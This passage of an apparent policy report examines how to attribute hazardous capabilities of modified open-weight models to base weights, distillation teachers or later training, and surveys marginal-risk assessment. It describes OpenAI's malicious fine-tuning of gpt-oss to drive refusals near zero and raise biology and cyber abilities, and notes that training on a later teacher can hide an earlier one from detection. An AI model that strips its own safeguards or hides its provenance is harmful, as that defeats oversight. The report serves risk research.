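performance gap recovered = (descendant − base) / (teacher − base)

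If the teacher in the invented example scores 90 on the hazard test, the descendant of the released weights has recovered (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 50% of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's. The descendant of the substitute has recovered (55 − 35) / (90 − 35) = 36% of its gap.

This measures transfer, or how much of the teacher's advantage reached the descendant. The 50% doesn't mean that the teacher is responsible for half of the growth, since all 25 points disappear without the teacher. If the teacher had scored 65, the same descendant would have recovered 100% of the gap, although the descendant would be no more dangerous and its base would have contributed just as much.

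The ratio can also change even if the models stay the same. If the releaser tested more carefully and found that its weights could score 45 on release day, the recovered share would drop to 20 / 45 = 44%.

The ratio becomes meaningless when the teacher is hardly better than the base. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained very small models to summarise and label news articles. One label was how deeply an article treats its subject. The base got this right 51.2% of the time, the teacher 48.4% and the descendants 42.7% on average. The ratio comes out at about 300%, even though the descendants became worse at the task. Chaganti recommends reporting the differences in points alongside the ratio, which seems like the minimum.

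### The same teacher with different bases

DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on the same examples, so comparing them shows the effect of changing only the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024 (a 30-problem American mathematics competition for school students), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

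| Descendant | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Models trained on the same data scored from 28.9 to 72.6 on the competition problems. Most of that difference is associated with model size, though the gains shrink as models get larger. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds 14.2 points, and going from 14 to 32 billion adds 2.9.

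The family of the base also matters, but its effect depends on the test. The 7B Qwen model is 5.1 points ahead of the 8B Llama model in mathematics, level with it in science and 2 points behind in programming. The Qwen base was Alibaba's mathematics version, which may explain the pattern. The Llama 70B model started from weights that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the others. A mathematics test can't show how much a base contributes to a biological hazard, and these results suggest that even the ranking of the bases could be different.

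### The same base without a teacher

DeepSeek also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the base model and removing the teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. After more than 10,000 steps, the model solved 47.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. The distilled version also scored 7.1 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17.0 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

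The 25.6-point difference in mathematics can't all be attributed to the teacher, because the two models also differ in training method and data. One learned by trial and error on mathematics, programming and science problems, while the other imitated written answers, which also included general writing and factual questions. DeepSeek trained the distilled models only by imitation, and says that adding reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially.

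The control's score depends on the training method. *DAPO* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on the same base, again without a teacher. A basic version of the method reached 30% on AIME 2024, and five adjustments raised that to 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. R1's apparent contribution is therefore 43 points against the basic version but 23 against the adjusted one. A weak control makes the teacher's contribution look larger, and attributions made soon after a release will usually rely on one because people are still working out how to train the model.

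According to *DAPO*, the base scored close to zero before any of this training, so roughly 50 of the distilled model's 73 points were within reach without a teacher. Those points can't simply be credited to the release, because the adjustments in *DAPO* appeared in 2025, after Alibaba had published the weights. They are later inputs, just as R1 is. A releaser could have found some of these adjustments on release day with enough effort, but how many is a matter of judgement.

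Whether a base model can improve without a teacher depends on the model. In early trials, DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME from reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and succeeded only with larger ones. In a later comparison in the same report, a small model did better, with the mathematics-specialised Qwen2-Math-7B reaching 22.3%. A teacher seems close to essential for some small base models and more of a shortcut for large ones.

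### The same base with different teachers and questions

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a stronger descendant. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples each, changing one step of the data preparation in each experiment. The descendant averaged 41.6 across eight tests of mathematics, programming and science when R1 answered the mathematics training questions, 44.2 when QwQ-32B answered them, and 30.6 when Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus did. Yet R1 itself outscores QwQ on several of the tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

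QwQ's advantage as a teacher in *OpenThoughts* may be partly due to its similarity to the base model, since both come from Alibaba. In the larger experiment by Yang and colleagues, QwQ was a better teacher than R1 for all four Qwen bases but a slightly worse one for Llama.

Yang and colleagues found that a teacher's own score was only weakly related to its students' results (an average correlation of 0.23), and its size was hardly related at all. How well the teacher's text suited the base model was a better predictor. The best text had a low probability under the base model, so there was something to learn, but its words still ranked high among the model's candidates for the next word. A measure combining these two properties had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results and could be calculated from 200 answers per teacher.

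Qwen-3-4B reached 47.9 when trained on answers from gpt-oss-120b, a strong teacher, and 61.9 when trained on answers from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, a teacher no bigger than the base model. A developer who tested only the more famous teacher before release would have underestimated the achievable score by at least 14 points. It is better to screen many teachers for fit with little compute, and then train on the most suitable ones.

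The choice of questions can matter more than the choice between two good teachers. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, with R1 answering all of them. The best source led to an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Replacing R1 with QwQ changed the average by only about 2 points for programming questions and 2.6 for mathematics. Discarding bad answers was not significantly better than keeping every answer. An attribution that lists only "weights" and "teacher" therefore counts the modifier's skill in choosing questions as the teacher's contribution, or as the base's.

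Chaganti's July 2026 study used three teachers and one base model, Qwen3-0.6B. A panel of three AI models graded the summaries against a checklist and supplied the reference labels.

| How the base was prepared | Summary score | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 56.3 | 47.9 |
| Untouched, with two or three examples in the prompt | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| Trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.9 | 57.8 |
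| Trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1 | 55.3 |
| Trained by a commercial service using gpt-oss-120b | 71.0 | 66.3 |

The comparison between the two 8B teachers is fairly clean, because both labelled the same 401 articles and Chaganti trained three students from each with identical settings. The reasoning model's students wrote much better summaries, while the ordinary model's students did no better than the base model. Chaganti concludes that the reasoning model's students inherited something from its reasoning training, although they saw only its final answers. The two teachers also differ in other ways, as Chaganti acknowledges, so the improvement can be attributed to the reasoning model as a whole but not to its reasoning training alone.

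The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is confounded. The high label accuracy could be due to that teacher's much larger size, the additional training data the service generated, or chance, since there was only one run. Chance is a serious problem because the three students of the reasoning teacher ranged from 46.9 to 64.5 on the labels when only the random seed changed.

The second row of the table may matter most for attribution. A few examples in the prompt add 13.9 points to the summary score without any training, while training on the reasoning teacher's answers appears to add 18.8. If the releaser could have written such examples without the teacher's help, the release-day score is 70.2, the growth is 4.9 points rather than 18.8, and the performance gap recovered falls from 58% to 27%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the same point about reinforcement learning. They argue that if training is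 supposed to have improved a model's reasoning, the model should at least beat a well-prompted base model, which requires no training.

### Gains that were already in the weights

Drug trials use placebos to find out how much of an improvement comes from the drug, and training experiments can use random rewards in a similar way. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but gave rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and even rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

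The correct answers therefore appear to account for less than 8 points of the gain, with the rest somehow already in the base model. But Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards, and some became worse.

Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often writes code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, whatever the reward. This increase can't explain the whole improvement in accuracy, because at those accuracies, using code in every answer would have added less than 12 points. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* adds a mechanism. The training method limits how far each update can move the model, and this limit also strengthens whatever the model already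 tends to do.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these with correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement.

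They also found that the starting score was too low, because the official chat format considerably reduced the Qwen base's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore came from the model adapting to the format.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists the side effect of the training method, the leaked test problems and the general strength of the model as competing explanations and regards the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, from the same month, describes random-reward training of an OLMo-2 model in which the "problems" were strings of random tokens following an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. These results make it harder to treat the effect as peculiar to Qwen. The questions contained no mathematics and the rewards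 contained no information, so it is hard to see where the gain could have come from except the weights.

Under all three explanations, the gain from random rewards doesn't come from the new data. They differ on whether the gain is real. A model that remembers the answers to a test hasn't become better at mathematics. For hazards, memorisation can matter in itself, because a model that has memorised a dangerous procedure may be dangerous for that reason, though memorising a multiple-choice answer key doesn't make it so. The sensible precaution is to test with questions written after the base's training data was collected. It would also be worthwhile to include a placebo run in a release-day test. Any gain from that run belongs in the release-day score, since the releaser could have got it without any later input.

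### Knowledge that was missing from the weights

A gain is easier to attribute to new data when the base model never had the relevant knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such base models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, all with the same architecture and the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on the full collection. For others, the researchers first removed documents that their filters flagged as related to biological threats. A deliberately broad filter removed around 8% of the main collection.

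The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, but no worse on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout this training.

How quickly a model regains a dangerous ability is useful evidence of where the knowledge came from. If a small amount of training restores the ability, it was probably in the weights all along and should count toward the release-day score. If hundreds of millions of tokens of specialised text restore only part of it, whoever modified the model is supplying it.

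Restored knowledge may not be entirely the modifier's contribution. Removing the new text removes the whole gain, so the text's but-for contribution is all of it. But the base also has a but-for contribution, because the same text would do very little for a network that hadn't already learned language. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, so the filter had removed the facts but left the general ability to work with them. It therefore seems fair to attribute the facts to whoever supplied them and the general ability to the releaser, although a hazard test score depends on both and can't be neatly divided between them.

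Growth alone is misleading in such cases. In another invented example, the filtered version of the release scores 25, and a modifier raises it to 38 by retraining it on hazardous text, so its growth is 13 points. The unfiltered version scores 40 without retraining, so its growth is zero. Someone who judged releasers by growth alone would prefer the unfiltered model, even though it is more dangerous from the first day and requires no effort from the modifier. Readers need to consider growth together with the release-day score, and preferably with the amount of data and computing it took.

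A releaser also can't assume that filtering worked. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results, including a test that found one filter ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Removing text about a whole field of science seems to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while filtering for narrow topics or general bad behaviour doesn't. The only way to find out whether a filter worked is to retrain the model.

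### Limits of swap experiments

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, programming and news summaries, which are convenient to study because they are harmless and, in the first two cases, easy to mark. Dangerous work in biology or chemistry depends more on specialised facts and practical experience, so the base model's knowledge may matter more there and a teacher's style of reasoning less. This is a guess that the results above can't confirm.

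Small gains may also be noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports new tests of several models that other groups had made by further training DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the new test found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models improved on AIME 2024 but did not improve significantly on AIME 2025. Hazard tests are often small too, so an attribution that depends on a difference of three or four points needs many repeated runs.

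A more awkward difficulty is that the "no teacher" control may already have been trained on a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train its V3 base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it hadn't included them intentionally. Chaganti notes that Qwen3-0.6B and the reasoning model that taught it were both products of distillation. A swap design credits the releaser with everything in the base, including what the releaser took from others. To avoid part of this problem, DeepSeek ran one experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so some of the gain didn't depend on copying a reasoning model. Few bases released since then allow such a clean test.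 Tracing individual sentences back to a teacher might help, but it is a different kind of evidence.

Finally, the experiment can't include teachers that don't exist yet. On hazardous chemistry tasks, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that an open 70-billion-parameter model recovered about 39% of the performance gap using a teacher from 2024, and that more capable teachers produced larger gains. The base model's contribution to those larger gains can also change after release, because the interaction between base and teacher can differ with each new teacher. A releaser can repeat the experiment with a series of older teachers to see whether gains rise with teacher ability, but the next teacher may suit its model unusually well or hardly at all.

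## Tracing an existing model back to its teachers

Swap experiments require control over the base, the teacher and the data. But a worrying descendant may already be in circulation, and its maker may have kept no records, refuse to share them or give an account that others dispute. An investigator can then work only with the descendant, perhaps the released weights it started from, and whatever text the suspected teachers produce on request. That is often enough to identify the teacher, and sometimes enough to tell which of the descendant's sentences are more typical of the teacher than of the base. It is much harder to work out how many points the teacher added to the descendant's hazard score.

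### Identifying the teacher

Comparing the descendant's text with each suspected teacher's is a poor way to identify the teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the outputs of five open models. Ordinary measures of textual similarity were barely better than guessing at telling the teachers apart. Picking the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable.

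Grammatical patterns were a better guide to the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced words with their parts of speech and looked for the 50 most common four-word patterns. A simple classifier using these patterns picked the right teacher between about 50% and 70% of the time, depending on the task, against 20% for guessing. This is a useful lead, but not enough evidence to accuse whoever modified a model. The conditions were also favourable, since the true teacher was always among the five candidates and the students had no further training.

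An earlier version of the descendant helps a great deal. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how much more probable those answers became between the earlier version and the descendant. Their method, DistillDetect, gives each candidate this score:

score = average log-probability of the candidate's answers under the descendant − average log-probability of the same answers under the earlier version

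The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students on the outputs of three teachers. The true teacher ranked first among four candidates for all 19. They also tested DeepSeek's six distilled models and s1.1-32B, which another group trained on R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven.

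However, this success depended on having R1's written reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify the teacher of any of the seven. Many closed models show users only final answers or a summary of their reasoning, so the method may fail for some of the teachers that investigators most want to check.

One candidate always ranks first, even if the true teacher isn't among them, so Rawat and colleagues require a minimum lead over the runner-up. In one test, they set this minimum without using any students of the true teacher, then removed that teacher from the candidates. The method wrongly named another model for 5 of the 19 students. It made no such mistakes when they also used other students of the same teacher to set the minimum, but an investigator who doesn't know the teacher can't do that.

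### Finding a teacher after further training

Modifiers often train a distilled model again, and the version from before distillation may be missing. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method for this situation that needs only text.

1. Put the same questions to the descendant and to every candidate teacher.
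2. Convert the answers to parts of speech and count sequences of three to five. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, ignoring patterns that all the candidates use about equally.
3. Measure the distance between the descendant's answers and each profile.
4. Subtract the average distance of the other candidates from that profile, and divide by the spread of their distances.

The candidate with the lowest result is the likely teacher. The last step corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's. Investigators can also set a minimum lead, as with DistillDetect, and name no teacher if no candidate reaches it.

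Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 16 public models. Two were Alibaba's mathematics base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were the "parents" that DeepSeek made from them by distilling R1. The other twelve were descendants that various groups made by training those parents further, in ten cases without additional R1 text. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics questions and two of conversational ones.

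| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| DistillDetect, compared with the original base | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, compared with the distilled parent | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Grammar classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

SCOUT also traced both parents to R1 and neither of the bases.

The fall from 12 to 3 comes from using the wrong earlier model. The parent had already learned R1's style, so subtracting its probabilities removes the style that the test is meant to detect and leaves only the effects of the later training. An investigator could easily make this mistake, because the modifier did start from the parent.

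SCOUT's perfect score is less conclusive than it looks because all twelve descendants share one teacher and two closely related bases. Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public model series, which had five teachers in total, from the base through each later stage of training. After distillation, every model was closer to its documented teacher, relative to the other candidate teachers, than its base had been. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which teacher to look for.

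### When the evidence points to the wrong teacher

Candidate teachers are hard to tell apart when they are closely related. Jang and colleagues tested seven public models trained on R1's outputs, adding the other six to each model's list of candidate teachers. SCOUT had identified R1 as the teacher of all seven when given the original ten candidates, but did so for only one with the longer list. DistillDetect, given the correct base for comparison, still identified R1 for six. Text alone may therefore show only that a model learned from R1 or from another model trained on R1. These possible teachers can have different owners and terms of use.

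Training on a later teacher's answers can also hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues trained students on one teacher's answers and then on 1,000 answers from a second teacher. They removed the second teacher from the candidates and checked whether SCOUT could still find the first. After 20 of the new answers, it found the first teacher in all 18 runs. After all 1,000, it did so in 6 of 18, the same rate as guessing among the three remaining candidates. Someone modifying a model could exploit this to conceal a teacher, so failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that nobody used it.

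Better analysis of the text can't fully solve this problem. Jang and colleagues prove that if two training histories lead to the same distribution of answers, a test that uses only the answers can't distinguish them better than a coin toss.

The opposite error is to treat resemblance as proof of distillation. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted an open model to the writing of each of three commercial families (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and checked which adaptation best predicted a given text. For six distilled models with known teachers, the method matched 63.3% to 93.6% of the texts to the correct family. Among recent models with no documented teacher, Kimi-K2.6 most resembled Claude in 85.2% of its texts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT in 90.6%.

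These figures are as high as those for models with known teachers. The resemblance is evidence of some connection, but it doesn't show how the connection arose. Although some AI companies have accused others of distilling their models, Ko and colleagues don't assume that anyone distilled these models. A developer might have trained on a company's outputs deliberately, used another model that had learned from them, or collected web pages that contained them, as DeepSeek says happened with its V3 base.

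A teacher model can itself have an undisclosed teacher. Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version and identified R1 as the most likely source of the change, though they call this result preliminary. If it is right, some of what was attributed to QwQ as a teacher in the swap experiments came from R1.

### Sorting a descendant's sentences

An investigator who has the suspected teacher and the original base model can examine the descendant's answers one sentence at a time. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls this provenance tracing and uses "student" for the base model before distillation.

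1. The descendant answers a set of test questions, and the investigator splits its answers into sentences.
2. The investigator feeds the answers back into the teacher, the student and the descendant, and records the probability that each model gives to every token, given the text before it.
3. For each model, the probability of a sentence is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, exp(mean of log p). This stops long sentences from scoring low simply because they are long.
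4. The investigator compares the three probabilities, T for the teacher, S for the student and D for the descendant, and takes the first category that fits:
   - **Shared:** all three are within α of one another.
   - **Teacher:** T − S is greater than β.
   - **Student:** S − T is greater than β.
   - **Boosted:** T and S are within β of each other, but the sentence isn't shared. Usually D is higher than both.

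Liu and colleagues set α at 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible. They chose β separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, to minimize overlap between the categories. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the rule with β at 0.15.

| Sentence | Teacher | Student | Descendant | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | Shared |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Teacher |
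| C | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Student |
| D | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Boosted |

Sentence D would count as a teacher sentence if β were 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that their main comparisons between right and wrong answers held for different values of β, but the exact share of sentences in each category depends on the value chosen.

They applied the method to three models on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Two were distilled models from DeepSeek, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The third was LIMO-v2, which another group made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 examples from more than one teacher. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the models' output.

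Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of an answer, where the models analysed the question and planned a response. In the 7B model they also became dominant after about 4,000 tokens, roughly the longest text its base model could handle. This is some of the clearest evidence in the study that a teacher supplied something the base lacked.

In the two DeepSeek models, teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. This is only a correlation, but Liu and colleagues followed it up with a training experiment in which they chose the answer with the most teacher sentences for each question. This raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing at random. Such answers also tend to be longer, so the teacher sentences may not account for the whole improvement.

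The method gives misleading results if the investigator suspects the wrong teacher. Liu and colleagues tested this by treating gpt-oss-120b as the teacher of a model they had distilled from R1. Teacher sentences became the rarest category and student sentences became relatively common. An investigator can use this pattern to check whether a suspected teacher is the right one, but needs that model's probabilities, which outsiders can seldom get if it is closed.

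### Why boosted sentences leave the attribution open

Before training on the teacher's answers, the student could already write a boosted sentence and was about as likely to do so as the teacher. The training made the sentence more frequent. The releaser is right that the modifier's training caused the increase, and the modifier is right that the released weights already had the ability. The joint points in the invented example present the same difficulty.

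Any points the boosted sentences bring count as growth if only the teacher's answers could have made those sentences so frequent. If the releaser could have made them just as frequent on release day, the points belong in the release-day score. The random-reward experiments suggest that something other than the teacher would sometimes have had the same effect. The sentence probabilities can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to train the base again without the teacher.

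Boosted sentences don't always improve a model's score. Many of them check earlier steps or change the line of reasoning. They were more common in wrong answers from the two DeepSeek models, but more common in correct answers from LIMO-v2, at least in the later stages. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation can activate behaviors in the student that don't help it.

### Why a teacher's identity doesn't measure its contribution

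A teacher's style can show up in a student after very little training. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the true teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. Those 32 answers probably wouldn't account for much of a descendant's ability, but the investigator would name the same teacher as if the student had trained on a thousand.

In experiments with two successive teachers, SCOUT identified the second teacher in every run by the end of the second round of training. When that teacher was the stronger of the two, median accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points on both mathematics tests. When it was the weaker, accuracy fell by 10.5 points on one and 13.6 on the other. Identifying the teacher therefore didn't show whether it had improved the model. Jang and colleagues note that they had no comparison models trained on the second teacher alone, so they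 can't say how much benefit from the first teacher survived.

Counting the sentences that came from a teacher doesn't measure how many points the teacher contributed. If half the sentences of the invented descendant that gained 25 points were teacher sentences, that wouldn't make the teacher responsible for 12.5 of those points, because one sentence containing a crucial fact can matter more than fifty about how to approach the question. Liu and colleagues came closest to comparing two teachers' contributions in their analysis of LIMO-v2. Sentences typical of R1 were more strongly associated with correct science answers than those typical of QwQ, while in mathematics the association was slightly stronger for QwQ. These associations don't show how far the score would fall without either teacher.

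Hazardous knowledge may also come from a source other than a teacher. If a modifier trains a filtered model on technical documents about pathogens, these methods may correctly find no teacher, even though the modifier supplied the dangerous facts. The tests above used mathematics, science, summaries and conversation, so how well the methods work on answers to hazardous questions is unknown.

### Records that would settle more

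Better records would turn much of this detective work into an ordinary experiment. The most useful ones are:

| Record | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base | Measure the starting score, and avoid comparing the descendant with an already distilled parent |
| Names and versions of all teachers, with dates of use | Tell close relatives apart, and check which teachers existed on release day |
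| Training questions and answers, with the source of each | Repeat the training without one teacher or one subject |
| Weights saved after each stage of training | Find the stage at which the hazard score rose, and detect teachers that later training has hidden |
| Training settings and random seeds | Repeat the runs closely enough to tell a real difference from chance |

The saved weights, or intermediate checkpoints, are probably the most valuable of these if the investigator can have only one besides the base. In another invented version of the example, the model scored 40 at release, 58 after training on the teacher's answers and 65 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The checkpoints would show that 18 of the 25 points were gained during training on the teacher's answers and 7 during reinforcement learning. They wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning would have added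 7 points without the teacher, or whether another base would have gained the same 18. To find out, the investigator would need the training data and a swap experiment.

Keeping such records is practical, at least for developers who want to. Jang and colleagues followed 13 series of checkpoints, all of which anyone can download, including those of several OLMo models. A modifier with something to hide won't publish its checkpoints, and a releaser can't make it do so, but the releaser can keep every version of its own base available and clearly labelled. With the right base, DistillDetect could pick R1 out from its close relatives for six models in seven, without any records from the people who trained those models.

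## Comparing a release with the open models already available

A complete training record would show which teacher and which data went into a dangerous descendant, but not whether modifiers could have made something equally dangerous from another open model. That depends on which other models people could download at the time, and developers often defend a release by pointing to those alternatives.

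### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the usual term for the danger a release adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. For example, an open model's accurate answers about dangerous pathogens add little risk by themselves if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

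They divide an assessment into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

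Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They note that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models increased the risk. The assessor considers later gains in capability mainly at the sixth step, and should state a forecast of them there, which is rather late given that these gains could decide the result.

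NTIA uses a similar definition but adds a comparison with other open models. It counts a risk from open models as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from non-AI technologies and smaller AI models, and from weights already in circulation. It includes existing weights because restrictions work best on models that are not yet public.

These comparisons can give different results. Suppose a closed model has a dangerous ability, and its developer lets only a few trusted organisations use it. The first open model with the same ability would greatly increase what a criminal can do, even though it doesn't advance what AI can do. The baseline should therefore be what an attacker can already use. Kapoor and colleagues add that nobody should assume a closed release is safer without checking how well its defences work.

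### Giving the substitute equal treatment

People who modify open models can train a substitute just as they can train the release, so a fair comparison gives both the same treatment. Suppose the invented release scores 34 as published and reaches its release-day score of 40 only after its developer fine-tunes it for the hazard test, and that the substitute scores 28 as published and 35 after the same fine-tuning.

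| Comparison | Points the release adds |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned release, substitute as published | 12 |
| Both as published | 6 |
| Both fine-tuned | 5 |
| Release as published, fine-tuned substitute | −1 |
| Both trained on the later teacher's outputs | 10 |

A developer could describe the same release as a 12-point increase or as slightly weaker than what people already have. The rows that matter to people who modify the models are the 5 points on release day and the 10 points after the later teacher arrives, because the two models get equal treatment in both.

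Equal treatment means the same teachers, the same data and the same budget for tuning, with whatever training settings suit each model best.

Two models with equal scores may also differ in how easily people can use them. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had open and closed models attempt simulated attacks on computer networks. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the main test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. An existing model that matches a release on the hazard test but costs ten times as much to run is only a partial substitute for it.

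### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other models before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make a nearly finished version as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

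They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then tried to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the other danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level there.

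OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering biology questions. The training data included public and internal questions, and browsing exercises from OpenAI's Deep Research product. The company's closed model o3 helped make some of the data by inserting errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, and gpt-oss then learned to find those errors.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was compared with o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table compares its results with those of the open models on OpenAI's four biology tests.

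| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that call for practical know-how | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three |
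| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in experiments that aren't described online | Significantly better |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other tests. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

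The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and tested it on a separate professional-level set. They also used five simulated networks that required several steps to attack. They compared gpt-oss only with o3, because they judged even OpenAI's best released models to be well below a dangerous level.

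Training improved the professional-level results by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the tests, and no model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

They also tried distillation, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3, but the gain was roughly zero. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The experiment is a rare direct measurement of a teacher's contribution on a hazard test, but it involved only one teacher, which may not have been much stronger than gpt-oss.

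Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing it. They also assessed it against an absolute threshold, OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

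#### What the comparisons leave out

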